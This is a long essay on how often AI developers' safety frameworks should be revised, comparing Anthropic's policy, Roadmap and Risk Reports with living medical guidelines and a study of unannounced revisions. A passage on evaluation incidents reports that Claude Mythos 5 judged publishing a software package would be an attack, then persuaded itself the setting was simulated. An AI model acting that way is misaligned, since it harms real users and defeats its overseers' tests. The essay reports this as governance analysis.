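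A third option is to let someone other than the developer call for a review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The Trust is closer to the company than a regulator would be, but its members are not responsible for releasing products. Developers could also choose triggers they do not control, such as a new law or a published incident, though some would work much better than others.

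The simplest safeguard is to keep a fixed review date as well, as the EU Code does. A company that ignores an event can then delay review only until that date. Anthropic's Risk Reports limit the delay to six months for questions about its models. But version 3.4 of its policy sets no date for reviewing whether the company's procedures are still the right ones, though it provides for a roughly yearly outside check on whether the company followed them.

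## The case for continuous updating

With fixed dates or triggers, a document stays unchanged until a review begins, and the review then usually covers the whole text. Continuous updating is meant to avoid both problems. Medical researchers have developed this approach in the most detail, first for summaries of research and then for treatment guidelines.

### Living systematic reviews

A systematic review summarizes all the studies researchers can find on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Guideline panels rely on these reviews, so a stale review can make a new guideline wrong. In research on brain and spinal injuries, it typically took between 2.5 and 6.5 years for a systematic review to include a study, according to *Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014). Review teams also commonly published more than a year after their last search for studies.

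Elliott and colleagues proposed a living systematic review, an online summary that a team updates as new studies appear. The team searches continuously and adds each relevant study to the analysis, so its workload is moderate and steady instead of coming in occasional intense bursts. Members can join and leave over the years, and those who stop contributing move from the author list to the acknowledgements.

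Repeating the analysis raises the risk of a false finding. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If a team tests again each time an equal batch of new data arrives, the chance of at least one false finding rises to about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. Sequential methods require stronger evidence at each test so that the total risk stays at 5%. Bayesian methods can start from a sceptical assumption that early data must overcome. Elliott and colleagues discussed both approaches and noted that statisticians disagree about using sequential methods in this setting.

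AI companies could run into the same problem. If a company reconsiders a capability threshold after every new test result, a noisy result will eventually favour loosening it, so anyone who wants a looser rule only has to wait.

### Updating one recommendation at a time

Living guidelines apply the same idea to medical advice. The GRADE Working Group (2020), a network that develops methods for rating medical evidence, summarises the founding argument, which Akl and colleagues made in 2017. Updating a whole guideline more often reduces the number of outdated recommendations at any moment, but it takes a great deal of work. Akl and colleagues therefore proposed that developers update each recommendation separately, as soon as relevant evidence arrives. A later group of 51 specialists kept this as a major principle in *A Framework for the Development of Living Practice Guidelines in Health Care*.

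Supporters say continuous updating gives readers the best current advice without a wait for the next edition. New editions can be slow to produce. The World Health Organization (WHO) typically needs one to two years to develop a guideline on pregnancy and childbirth, according to *Developing and applying a 'living guidelines' approach to WHO recommendations*. Under the living approach, WHO updates only the recommendations that need it, so it avoids paying for new research summaries and expert panels where the advice is unlikely to change. It also keeps a standing panel that can meet online, so staff do not have to recruit experts for each question.

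A living approach should help with provisions like Anthropic's stand-in test for automated research, which the company could have changed at once instead of waiting for the full rewrite of February 2026. But Anthropic had no better test ready, and more frequent updating would not have produced one.

### How living mode works

Living mode is a poor use of effort for most questions. It is most useful where evidence is emerging quickly, current knowledge is uncertain and new research may change decisions, as Elliott and a larger group of colleagues wrote in *Living systematic review* (2017). Australia's COVID-19 taskforce used a longer list, described in *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce*. Its panels considered:

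- the likely effect on patients
- the share of patients affected
- how much current practice varied
- the chance of new evidence
- how uncertain the existing evidence and advice were

A threshold for automated AI research would easily meet these criteria, but a rule that lets staff report violations anonymously probably would not, because new test results have little bearing on it.

How often teams search for new studies depends on how fast studies appear. The Australian taskforce searched every day and included preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, searched weekly for its COVID-19 guidelines and checked ongoing trials monthly, according to McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*. For Australia's living stroke guidelines, the search is often monthly,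 according to *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*. *The currency, completeness and quality of systematic reviews of acute management* describes a European project on brain injury that repeated its searches every three months and published the updates as supplements to the original reviews.

Most new studies should not change the advice. Elliott and colleagues matched the amount of checking to the size of the change:

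| Result of the search | What the team does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| No new studies | Updates the date of the last search | Nobody further |
| New studies that barely affect the results | Adds them to the review | An editor, for example |
| New studies that significantly change the results or conclusions | Rewrites the affected parts | Peer reviewers and editors, quickly |

Readers cite a version number and date, and library databases list a major update as a new publication.

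Besides new studies, NICE counted changes in the law, the withdrawal of a drug and new data on how the disease was behaving as possible reasons for an update. Once its staff had decided to update a recommendation, they published the result in 29 days on average. Some of these updates only corrected links or wording, and many others withdrew recommendations, so the average does not mean that NICE could rewrite any recommendation in a month.

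*How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* recommends that teams decide at the start when living mode will end and put the conditions in their published plan. Sensible conditions would be that the evidence has settled or that the question no longer matters much. Work can also end early for lack of money. Martínez García and colleagues set up continuous surveillance, a regular search for new evidence, for a Spanish pregnancy guideline, but stopped after a year when funds ran short, before they had revised any recommendations. If a team stops without announcing it, readers may assume an abandoned guideline is still being monitored and has needed no changes.

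### Remdesivir in the WHO guideline

WHO changed the recommendation on remdesivir, an antiviral, in its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs as the evidence changed. On 20 November 2020 its panel advised against giving the drug to patients in hospital with COVID-19, however severe their illness. Four trials with more than 7,000 patients had not shown that it improved survival. The panel made the recommendation "conditional", which signals uncertainty, and supported further trials.

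In September 2021 Gilead, which makes remdesivir, announced that early treatment with the drug had cut the risk of hospital admission or death by 87% in a trial of people who were not in hospital but were at high risk of serious illness. A medical journal published the full results, from 562 patients, on 22 December. On 22 April 2022 WHO began to suggest remdesivir for patients with mild or moderate illness who were at high risk of going to hospital.

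WHO was still reviewing its advice for sicker patients, and in September 2022 it conditionally recommended the drug for severe cases but not for critical ones. It had first recommended corticosteroids for severely ill patients in September 2020, and it did not change that recommendation in any of these rounds.

The April revision came four months after the trial's full publication, which was slow for a pandemic but much faster than one to two years. The panel did not have to reopen the guideline's settled advice, and each new version gave doctors a current answer for a particular group of patients. This worked partly because the advice on one drug rarely depends on the exact wording of the advice on another.

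### Anthropic's split into three parts

Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "a living document" and promises to update it continually as it learns more. This is a weaker sense of "living" than the medical one. The policy neither provides for regular searches for new evidence nor grades changes by size, and the company's safety officer proposes updates "as needed".

The structure that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 is closer to the medical model, because it separates material that changes at different speeds.

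| Part | What it holds | When it changes | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | Capability thresholds, recommendations for the whole industry, procedures | When the company sees a need | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy, most with target dates | When the company meets, moves or drops a goal | The policy names no approver |
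| Risk Reports | Evidence about the models, the safeguards in place and an overall judgement of risk | A new report every three to six months | The chief executive and the safety officer, with the board and the Trust in some cases |

The company had already started moving details out of the policy. In 2024 it dropped its fixed list of tests because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. In 2026 it gave a similar reason for dropping its lists of future safeguards, which it had found "overly rigid".

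Anthropic gives a different main reason for the Roadmap. Many safety projects need several departments to cooperate, and the company hopes public goals will push them to do so. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested a simpler reason for keeping the goals out of the policy: "they get updated a lot".

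Anthropic (2026) logged twelve updates to the Roadmap between 2 April and 19 October. In May it postponed the first stage of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that the same staff could work on more urgent improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly met the goal, although it had put most of its effort into building prototype systems and less into physical security.

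Another entry records a goal that Anthropic met early. The company had promised to build an automated system that would attack its safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. In a comparison on its biological weapons filters, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 cases, and took a day or two compared with weeks or months for the outsiders. Anthropic then removed the goal from the page.

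If these goals had been part of the policy, the board would have had to approve each change. The log also gives a date and usually a reason for each change, which is more than Microsoft gave when it doubled its review interval. Some of the logged changes drop or soften a goal, though, which is one argument for revising rarely.

The Roadmap also shows a weakness of updating piece by piece. Its list of goals is dated 19 October 2026, but a section further down on "today's" capabilities is dated 22 February. The October log replaces the project name "provable inference" with "inference verification", while the older text still uses the first name. The older text also expects the company to have completed most of a list of goals that includes its work on upholding Claude's constitution, a goal that Anthropic retired in October. (The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how its models should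 behave.)

These slips are minor, but similar ones in a safety policy could matter. A threshold, the test for it and the safeguards it requires all depend on one another, so a company that changes one needs to check the others. A policy updated in pieces therefore still needs an occasional full review.

Readers also need access to the old wording to hold a company to a living document. Anthropic keeps every version of its policy online and published redlines (copies with all the changes marked) for its three small revisions in April and May 2026. It lists none for the February rewrite, which changed the most.

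### What the Risk Reports add

A Risk Report covers how Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe, each model's test results, the safeguards, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Each report must also discuss notable cases where the company's practice differed from what it had described in the last one. This helps correct old reports, because the company has to compare its earlier account with what happened.

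The second report, published on 14 August 2026, ran to 186 pages and revealed that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company also disclosed running 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, and that it downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports at first but now thought he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to.

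Even a new Risk Report is slightly out of date. Since July 2026, each report has described Anthropic as of a coverage date that can be up to 30 days before publication. The August report stopped at 15 July, 30 days before it was published. Anthropic made this change so that staff would not have to add recent events at short notice, which is reasonable, and the gap is much smaller than the year or more that is common in systematic reviews. But if the next report takes the full six months, by then the previous one will describe the company as it was about seven months earlier.

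### Off-cycle updates

Important changes can happen between Risk Reports, so Anthropic must also publish "off-cycle updates" when it has a significantly more capable or riskier model.

Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of the rule. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026, the day the new policy took effect. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April, when it publicly announced the model. The company concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

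Three days later it corrected the document. One change clarified that staff had tested only one key component of the monitoring system against attack, not the whole system. This is a good example of continuous updating, since a reader on 11 April had a more accurate account than a reader on 7 April, and a changelog at the front listed the changes.

A critic argued in the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* that the update came too late. Anthropic's partner companies had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, and the critic thought this probably counted as public deployment, which should have prompted an immediate update. The policy did not define public deployment. For internal use, the 30-day limit began only when the company determined that the model posed significant extra risk, and the policy set no deadline for that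 decision. The critic was unsure whether Anthropic had broken the internal-use rule.

Anthropic revised the off-cycle rule in May. The company now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, not only those in the latest Risk Report, so it does not have to repeat an analysis for each release. The rule on timing still does not define public deployment or set a deadline for the decision.

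Outside review can be even slower. METR published its criticism of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. It released two versions, one on the report it first received and one on the text as it expected Anthropic to revise it. This is close to peer review of a living document, and readers can compare the versions to see what changed. But a thorough review takes time, and by May the public had more reason to worry about the newer model.

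### Interim updates to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarizes research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI. It is written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and governments use it as a common reference. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The group decided that one publication a year was not enough, because important changes in AI could happen within months or even weeks. It published two shorter "Key Updates" between the annual editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and how developers manage risk.

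This is a compromise between a yearly edition and a living review. The group did not rewrite the January text, so readers had to combine it with the updates, much as readers of the European brain injury reviews had to look in the supplements. But everyone could cite a stable yearly edition, and the experts could concentrate on the topics that had changed most. This may be more practical than a text that changes every week for a document that many governments have to discuss.

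### Who holds the evidence

Living guidelines depend on evidence that outsiders can search. Researchers publish their trials in journals and usually register them in advance, so NICE could check each month on unfinished studies. Companies do keep some of this evidence private for a time. Gilead, for example, announced its headline result three months before the full data appeared. But a guideline panel can usually find out that a trial exists, and the panel does not work for the drug's manufacturer.

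The company that wrote the policy holds much of the evidence about an AI model. METR used non-public material from Anthropic for its review, though its own tests and the public record of the model's use show that outsiders can find some of the evidence. A literature search could not have found the contractor exchanges, because only the company had records of them.

A company may also fail to look at its own evidence. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discussed a series of incidents during the company's evaluations. By Anthropic's account, the first happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July,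 two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A medical team that searches for new studies every week would be much more likely to notice a published study within three months.

GovAI also criticized the new Roadmap and Risk Reports for still relying largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a researcher would need to judge it, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

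Continuous updating would work better if someone outside the company could regularly search its records. Anthropic has said it will place independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually get. Its Roadmap sets a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

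## The case for revising seldom

Quick updates help keep a safety framework's description of current practice accurate, but the framework is also a promise about what the company will do later, when keeping that promise may be expensive. A company that expects a rule to block a profitable release has a strong reason to conclude that the rule needs improving. People who favour infrequent revision want to make it hard for the company to act on that conclusion.

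Their argument holds even if the company is honest. A company will usually keep a promise as long as keeping it is easier than changing it. A promise can survive fairly large temptations if changing the text takes a year of internal argument and a week of bad press, but hardly any if the company changes the text every two months and nobody notices. Each revision, even a sensible one, may therefore make the next one easier.

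Outsiders also need a stable text. Auditors check what a company does against what it has promised, and Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current version will accept every unannounced change as the new baseline. A researcher's score for a framework applies only to the version they read. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's have to decide whether to follow each change it makes.

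This argument is against frequent rewriting, so a company could accept it and still review its framework every month. It applies mainly to provisions on what the company must do about a dangerous model, since nobody loses a protection when a company replaces a hacking test that has become too easy with a harder one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) introduced the first version of its policy as a "public commitment to a concrete framework" and added that the framework would evolve. In the best-known clause, the company said it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described this promise as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

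The October 2024 version narrowed the clause. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for example by blocking some of the model's responses. If that failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also promised to pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

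Version 2.2, in force until February 2026, kept these terms. In it, Anthropic still summed up the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. A footnote let the company lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. According to GovAI, the 2023 exception had applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe.

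| Version | What Anthropic would do if safeguards were not ready | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Pause scaling or delay release | An extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (2025) | Use interim measures; if they failed, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models until security was ready | Another developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
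| 3.0 (2026) | Delay if it had a highly capable model and was clearly in the lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards that it could not yet match | None needed, because the promise is already conditional |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards but moved its stronger measures for future models into the industry recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. GovAI noticed that Anthropic used to start with high requirements that it could lower if competitors were careless, and now starts with lower ones that it will raise if competitors are careful or far behind.

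Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on all the leading developers. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

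Mowshowitz pointed out that the new conditions don't cover a close competitor with worse safeguards, which he considered the most likely situation. He assumed that in that case Anthropic would go ahead as long as it thought its own precautions were sufficiently better.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he objected to people treating the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky had always thought of the original as a first attempt, and would have pushed for a much less ambitious design if he had known that people would see any loosening as dishonourable.

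Karnofsky's main practical complaint was that Anthropic's old promises had become unachievable. Readers generally understood the next level of safeguards to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach the capabilities that required those safeguards. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that security in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

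He also thought the threat of a pause was distorting the company's judgement. Saying that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them. He did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted staff to be able to describe a risk without triggering a pause they considered pointless.

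Keeping the text fixed has a serious drawback, because a company that cannot change a rule may instead change its mind about whether the rule applies, which outsiders will find harder to see than an edit. The employee survey on automated research, which METR criticised, shows how much discretion such a judgement can involve. A fixed promise therefore needs someone without a stake in the answer to decide when its conditions are met.

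The same admission also counts against Anthropic. A commenter, aysja, argued that voluntary self-regulation has failed if a company cannot trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and Mowshowitz repeated the point. Removing the penalty may make the reports more honest, but it also removes the pause that an honest report was supposed to trigger.

Karnofsky's case against committing to a pause rests on what he calls a grey zone, in which a company can't show that the risk is either low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its model was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He feared that a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He still thought a unilateral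 pause might be right in some circumstances, but had little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

He credited the old policy with pushing many departments to cooperate on protecting Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. He thought most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal. If he is right, public goals could work nearly as well as a threatened pause. But the threat was in place throughout that period, so we cannot tell from Anthropic's experience how well public goals would have worked without it.

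When asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, Karnofsky said he had begun pushing for the change in February 2025 and that the process had been long and took a lot of effort. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits, so that it would be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons". He also wanted some friction to remain, though somewhat less than he had faced.

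### The people who relied on the promise

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic was right to admit before its promise came due that it would not keep it. But he argued that the company had broken its word to people who had relied on it, and that this would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. In his view, having a good reason for breaking a promise does not excuse a company from the consequences.

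Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, had once told a critic that the policy's conditions for a pause were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Another commenter replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

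Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, largely accepted the criticism. He thought the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the promises look more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He also said the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about AI safety. Karnofsky was more doubtful. He suspected the complaints had some truth, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what and who had made plans based on those promises.

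Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to obey the old text for its own sake. Habryka called it unworkable and thought the company should never have published it. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling for other reasons, and thought stopping because of an ill-judged promise would look like an accident. He complained that the company had gained goodwill from a promise and faced few consequences for dropping it.

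That complaint is a better argument for making promises carefully than for keeping a policy fixed for years. If Anthropic had written the condition about competitors into the main text in 2023, fewer people would have relied on an unconditional pause. The broken promise has also made the company's new promises less valuable. Mowshowitz now reads version 3.0 as a plan of action, and Habryka thinks Anthropic should say it is "intending" to do things.

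GovAI ended up fairly positive about Anthropic's rewrite because it preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. Its worry that other companies would follow is hard to test. Meta revised its framework six weeks after Anthropic's rewrite and replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high-risk level. Google DeepMind revised its framework ten days after Meta and strengthened more of its existing commitments than it weakened. Neither case is strong evidence about Anthropic's influence, since companies may spend months preparing such documents.

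### What the "Silent Revision" study measured

Zhu tried to measure how much of this kind of change readers can see. The study covers the twelve developers with frameworks and uses every public version Zhu could retrieve, along with any explanations the companies published for their revisions. Five of the twelve had only one labelled version, so the comparisons come from the other seven.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, listing every commitment in the older text, looking for its counterpart in the newer one, and then searching for new commitments. Each of the resulting 710 entries records whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document or to a section of recommendations.

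The next question was whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn about each material change. Zhu sorted the answers into three groups:

- **Announced:** the account identifies the change and its direction.
- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment or the type of commitment, but not what happened to it. Microsoft's vague line about its review interval is an example.
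- **Silent:** the account does not mention the change even in general terms.

The strict measure counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient measure does not. Four of the twelve pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so Zhu calculated the rates from the other eight. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate is (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 / 392 = 30%.

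| Type of change | Total | Silent | Partly announced | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 61 (33%) | 69 (37%) | 57 (30%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 16 (30%) | 12 (22%) | 26 (48%) |
| New | 151 | 41 (27%) | 53 (35%) | 57 (38%) |
| All | 392 | 118 (30%) | 134 (34%) | 140 (36%) |

By the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies left out the subject of a change about equally often in both cases. With loosened commitments, they more often mentioned the subject without saying that the commitment had become weaker, so readers would at least know where to look.

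Some of the changes that companies left out of their changelogs were substantial. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The later version has only an optional clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change. Zhu also found that Anthropic's changelog didn't mention the October 2024 change to the pause clause. In it, the company said it was maintaining its commitment to adequate safeguards.

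Zhu stresses that omitting weakened commitments from a changelog does not prove an intent to hide them. Its writers may be proud of the new measures and less aware of the commitments that became weaker.

### How far to trust the numbers

Language models from Anthropic's Claude family coded the changes, and no human apart from Zhu coded them independently. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries, then had a model repeat the coding three times and re-examined every entry on which any run differed.

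The re-examination lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved 80 changes from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The line between "silent" and "partly announced" is therefore hard to draw, and the 30% is much less certain than the 64%.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed almost completely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less on whether a company had fully or only partly announced them. None of these comparisons would reveal a shared blind spot. The coders were also made by the company whose revisions accounted for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has released the coding materials, so a human team or models from other developers could repeat the work.

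Eight pairs is a small sample, and changes within one revision are not independent, because the same people usually make them and write about them. Loosenings were more often unidentified than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs, which is some reassurance, but the margin ranged from 2 to 80 percentage points. Zhu's study also has no comparison group, so it does not show whether companies are better or worse at announcing changes than publishers of building codes or accounting standards.

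### Whether frequent revision weakens promises

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. That looks like strong evidence for revising seldom, since those changes made things worse for anyone relying on the old text.

But the 75% leaves out the 173 new commitments that Zhu counted. With those included, loosenings make up about 48% of all material changes. The 48% is imperfect too, because a new promise to publish a report may be worth much less than a lost promise to pause, and a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta. Still, the 75% alone could wrongly suggest that frameworks are mostly shrinking.

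Zhu also recorded whether a commitment became less demanding, but not whether it should have. In 54 cases a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and Zhu counted all of these as weakened.

Most importantly, the study shows whether revisions loosened or tightened commitments, but not what would have happened if companies had revised less often. In a rough test based on the dates of the versions, companies that waited longer loosened a larger share of what they changed. Loosenings made up 164 of 201 changes to existing commitments (82%) in the six pairs of versions more than nine months apart, and 66 of 105 (63%) in the six pairs less than eight months apart.

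This does not prove that waiting is harmful. All the shorter gaps belong to Google DeepMind and xAI, so the difference may reflect those two companies' habits. Both groups also loosened commitments at a similar rate, roughly two per framework per month. The sample is too small to settle the question, but it doesn't support the idea that frequent revision causes the loosening.

Anthropic's record points the same way. Its largest loosening, version 3.0, came after nine months without a revision, and 56 of that version's 60 changes to existing commitments were loosenings. Karnofsky says the pressure for a rewrite had been building for a year. The next revision came five weeks later, and Zhu found that it left 56 of 61 commitments unchanged, weakened four and added one. It may have changed so little only because the company had already removed most of what it wanted to remove.

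Long gaps between revisions may therefore lead to many changes at once. A big rewrite attracts more attention than a small edit, which helps people watching for broken promises, but it also makes individual changes easier to miss. While commentators argued about the pause, Anthropic also dropped its promise to maintain a watch list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in its account.

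### Redlines, change lists and outside approval

A company that publishes a redline cannot completely hide a change to the text. Zhu found that Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, but the company's written summaries did not identify two of them.

A redline marks a corrected date the same way as a weakened promise, and it doesn't show whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. This was unclear for two of the five changes in version 3.1, even with the redline. A redline also works badly for a complete rewrite. A redline of version 3.0 would probably have marked nearly every line.

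Zhu therefore proposes a legal duty to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The current rules on justifying changes do not require this. A company can explain at length why it revised a policy and still leave out most of what changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words but only three separate items, and by the strict measure it did not identify 58 of 86 material changes. Google DeepMind used 358 words and six items for its 2026 revision and had the lowest strict omission rate of the eight, at 48%.

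But a list does not help much if its items are vague. Microsoft also published six items and had the highest rate, at 86%. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but this seems to conflict with the finding that redlines can leave the direction unclear. A company would need to publish both a list and a redline.

The company would also decide which changes count as material. That may be manageable, because the coders in the study agreed closely on which changes were material, so an outsider could check the company's list. The EU's AI Office could already do this, since signatories to the EU Code send it their updates. But checking requires the old text, and Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework, so readers can see what the company says it changed but can't confirm it.

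These remedies address hidden changes, which are only part of the objection. A change list would have exposed the narrowing of the pause clause in 2024, but it would have made little difference to the removal of the pause in 2026, which Anthropic announced openly. A company can disclose every change it makes and still abandon any promise that becomes burdensome.

A promise is binding only if someone other than its author can refuse or delay a change. Anthropic's existing procedure requires the board's approval but only consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it did not prevent version 3.0 of the policy. The policy does not record what the Trust advised.

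The company also shortened the notice it gives. Version 2.2 required it to publish a new text before the changes took effect. Version 3.0 lets it publish on the day they take effect, as it did with version 3.0 itself. A month's notice would give employees, regulators and competitors time to object before looser rules became final.

A stricter rule could let the company tighten its policy immediately but require the Trust's consent to loosen it. This would protect people who rely on the promises without slowing down improvements. Someone would have to classify changes that do both, and treating them as loosenings, as Zhu does, would be a reasonable default. But a bad rule could stay in force while the company persuaded the Trust to drop it, and Karnofsky believes the old policy was doing harm every day. Even under this rule, the company could abandon a voluntary policy altogether, though only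 publicly.

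## How fast clinical guidelines go out of date

The sooner a text goes out of date, the more harm it does to leave it unchanged. Medical researchers' estimates of how long the median text stays current range from under a year to nearly six years. Much of the variation is because research teams tracked different things and used different criteria for "out of date".

### Whole guidelines

In the 1990s a US government agency, now called the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, published guidelines on conditions such as heart failure, depression and cataracts. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked whether the 17 still in circulation remained valid. They wrote to the 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and screened almost 7,000 titles for new evidence.

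Of the 17 guidelines, seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The team could not decide about the remaining one. From these results, it estimated that half the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6) and that 90% were still valid after 3.6 years (2.6 to 4.6).

According to *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), the agency's own account of the project, a guideline qualified for withdrawal if new evidence cast doubt on at least one key recommendation or showed that a new one was needed. The guidelines on heart failure and unstable angina met this criterion, while the two on pressure ulcers needed no change.

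The estimates that a tenth of guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years do not fit a constant obsolescence rate. A constant rate with a median of 5.8 years is 0.69/5.8, or about 0.12 per year, which would leave only about 65% of guidelines valid after 3.6 years, not 90%. The estimates imply a rate of about 0.03 per year over the first 3.6 years and about 0.27 per year over the next 2.2, so whole guidelines went out of date slowly at first and then quickly.

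The team assessed only 17 guidelines, which were already four to eight years old, according to *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*. Nobody had tracked them when they were one or two years old, so the early part of the curve is inferred.

English guidelines follow much the same pattern, though. *Survival Analysis of the Life-Span of NICE Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Alderson, Alderson and Tan, 2012) covers the more than 135 guidelines that NICE had published since 2002. About 86% were still up to date after three years, and the median lifetime was 60 months (51 to 69). If guidelines went out of date at a constant rate with the same median, only 66% would still have been valid at three years.

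### Where the three-year rule came from

In 2001, Shekelle's team recommended, as a general rule, that guideline bodies reassess their guidelines every three years. Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim (2006) explain in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* that the team estimated the age at which one guideline in ten would be out of date and used the lower end of the confidence interval. That was 2.6 years, which rounds up to three.

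The rule therefore depends on how much error the team was willing to accept. If the team had accepted half the guidelines going out of date before a review, the same method would have given five years. The one-in-ten share does not come from the data, and a body whose mistakes are more dangerous could reasonably choose one in fifty.

The three-year rule spread anyway. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Woolf and colleagues, 2012) reports that NICE began checking its guidelines every three years, and that the National Guideline Clearinghouse, an American database, required the same of the guidelines it listed. Martínez García and colleagues noted in their pregnancy study that 14 of 35 handbooks on guideline methods advised review within two to three years, and that developers found such timetables hard to keep.

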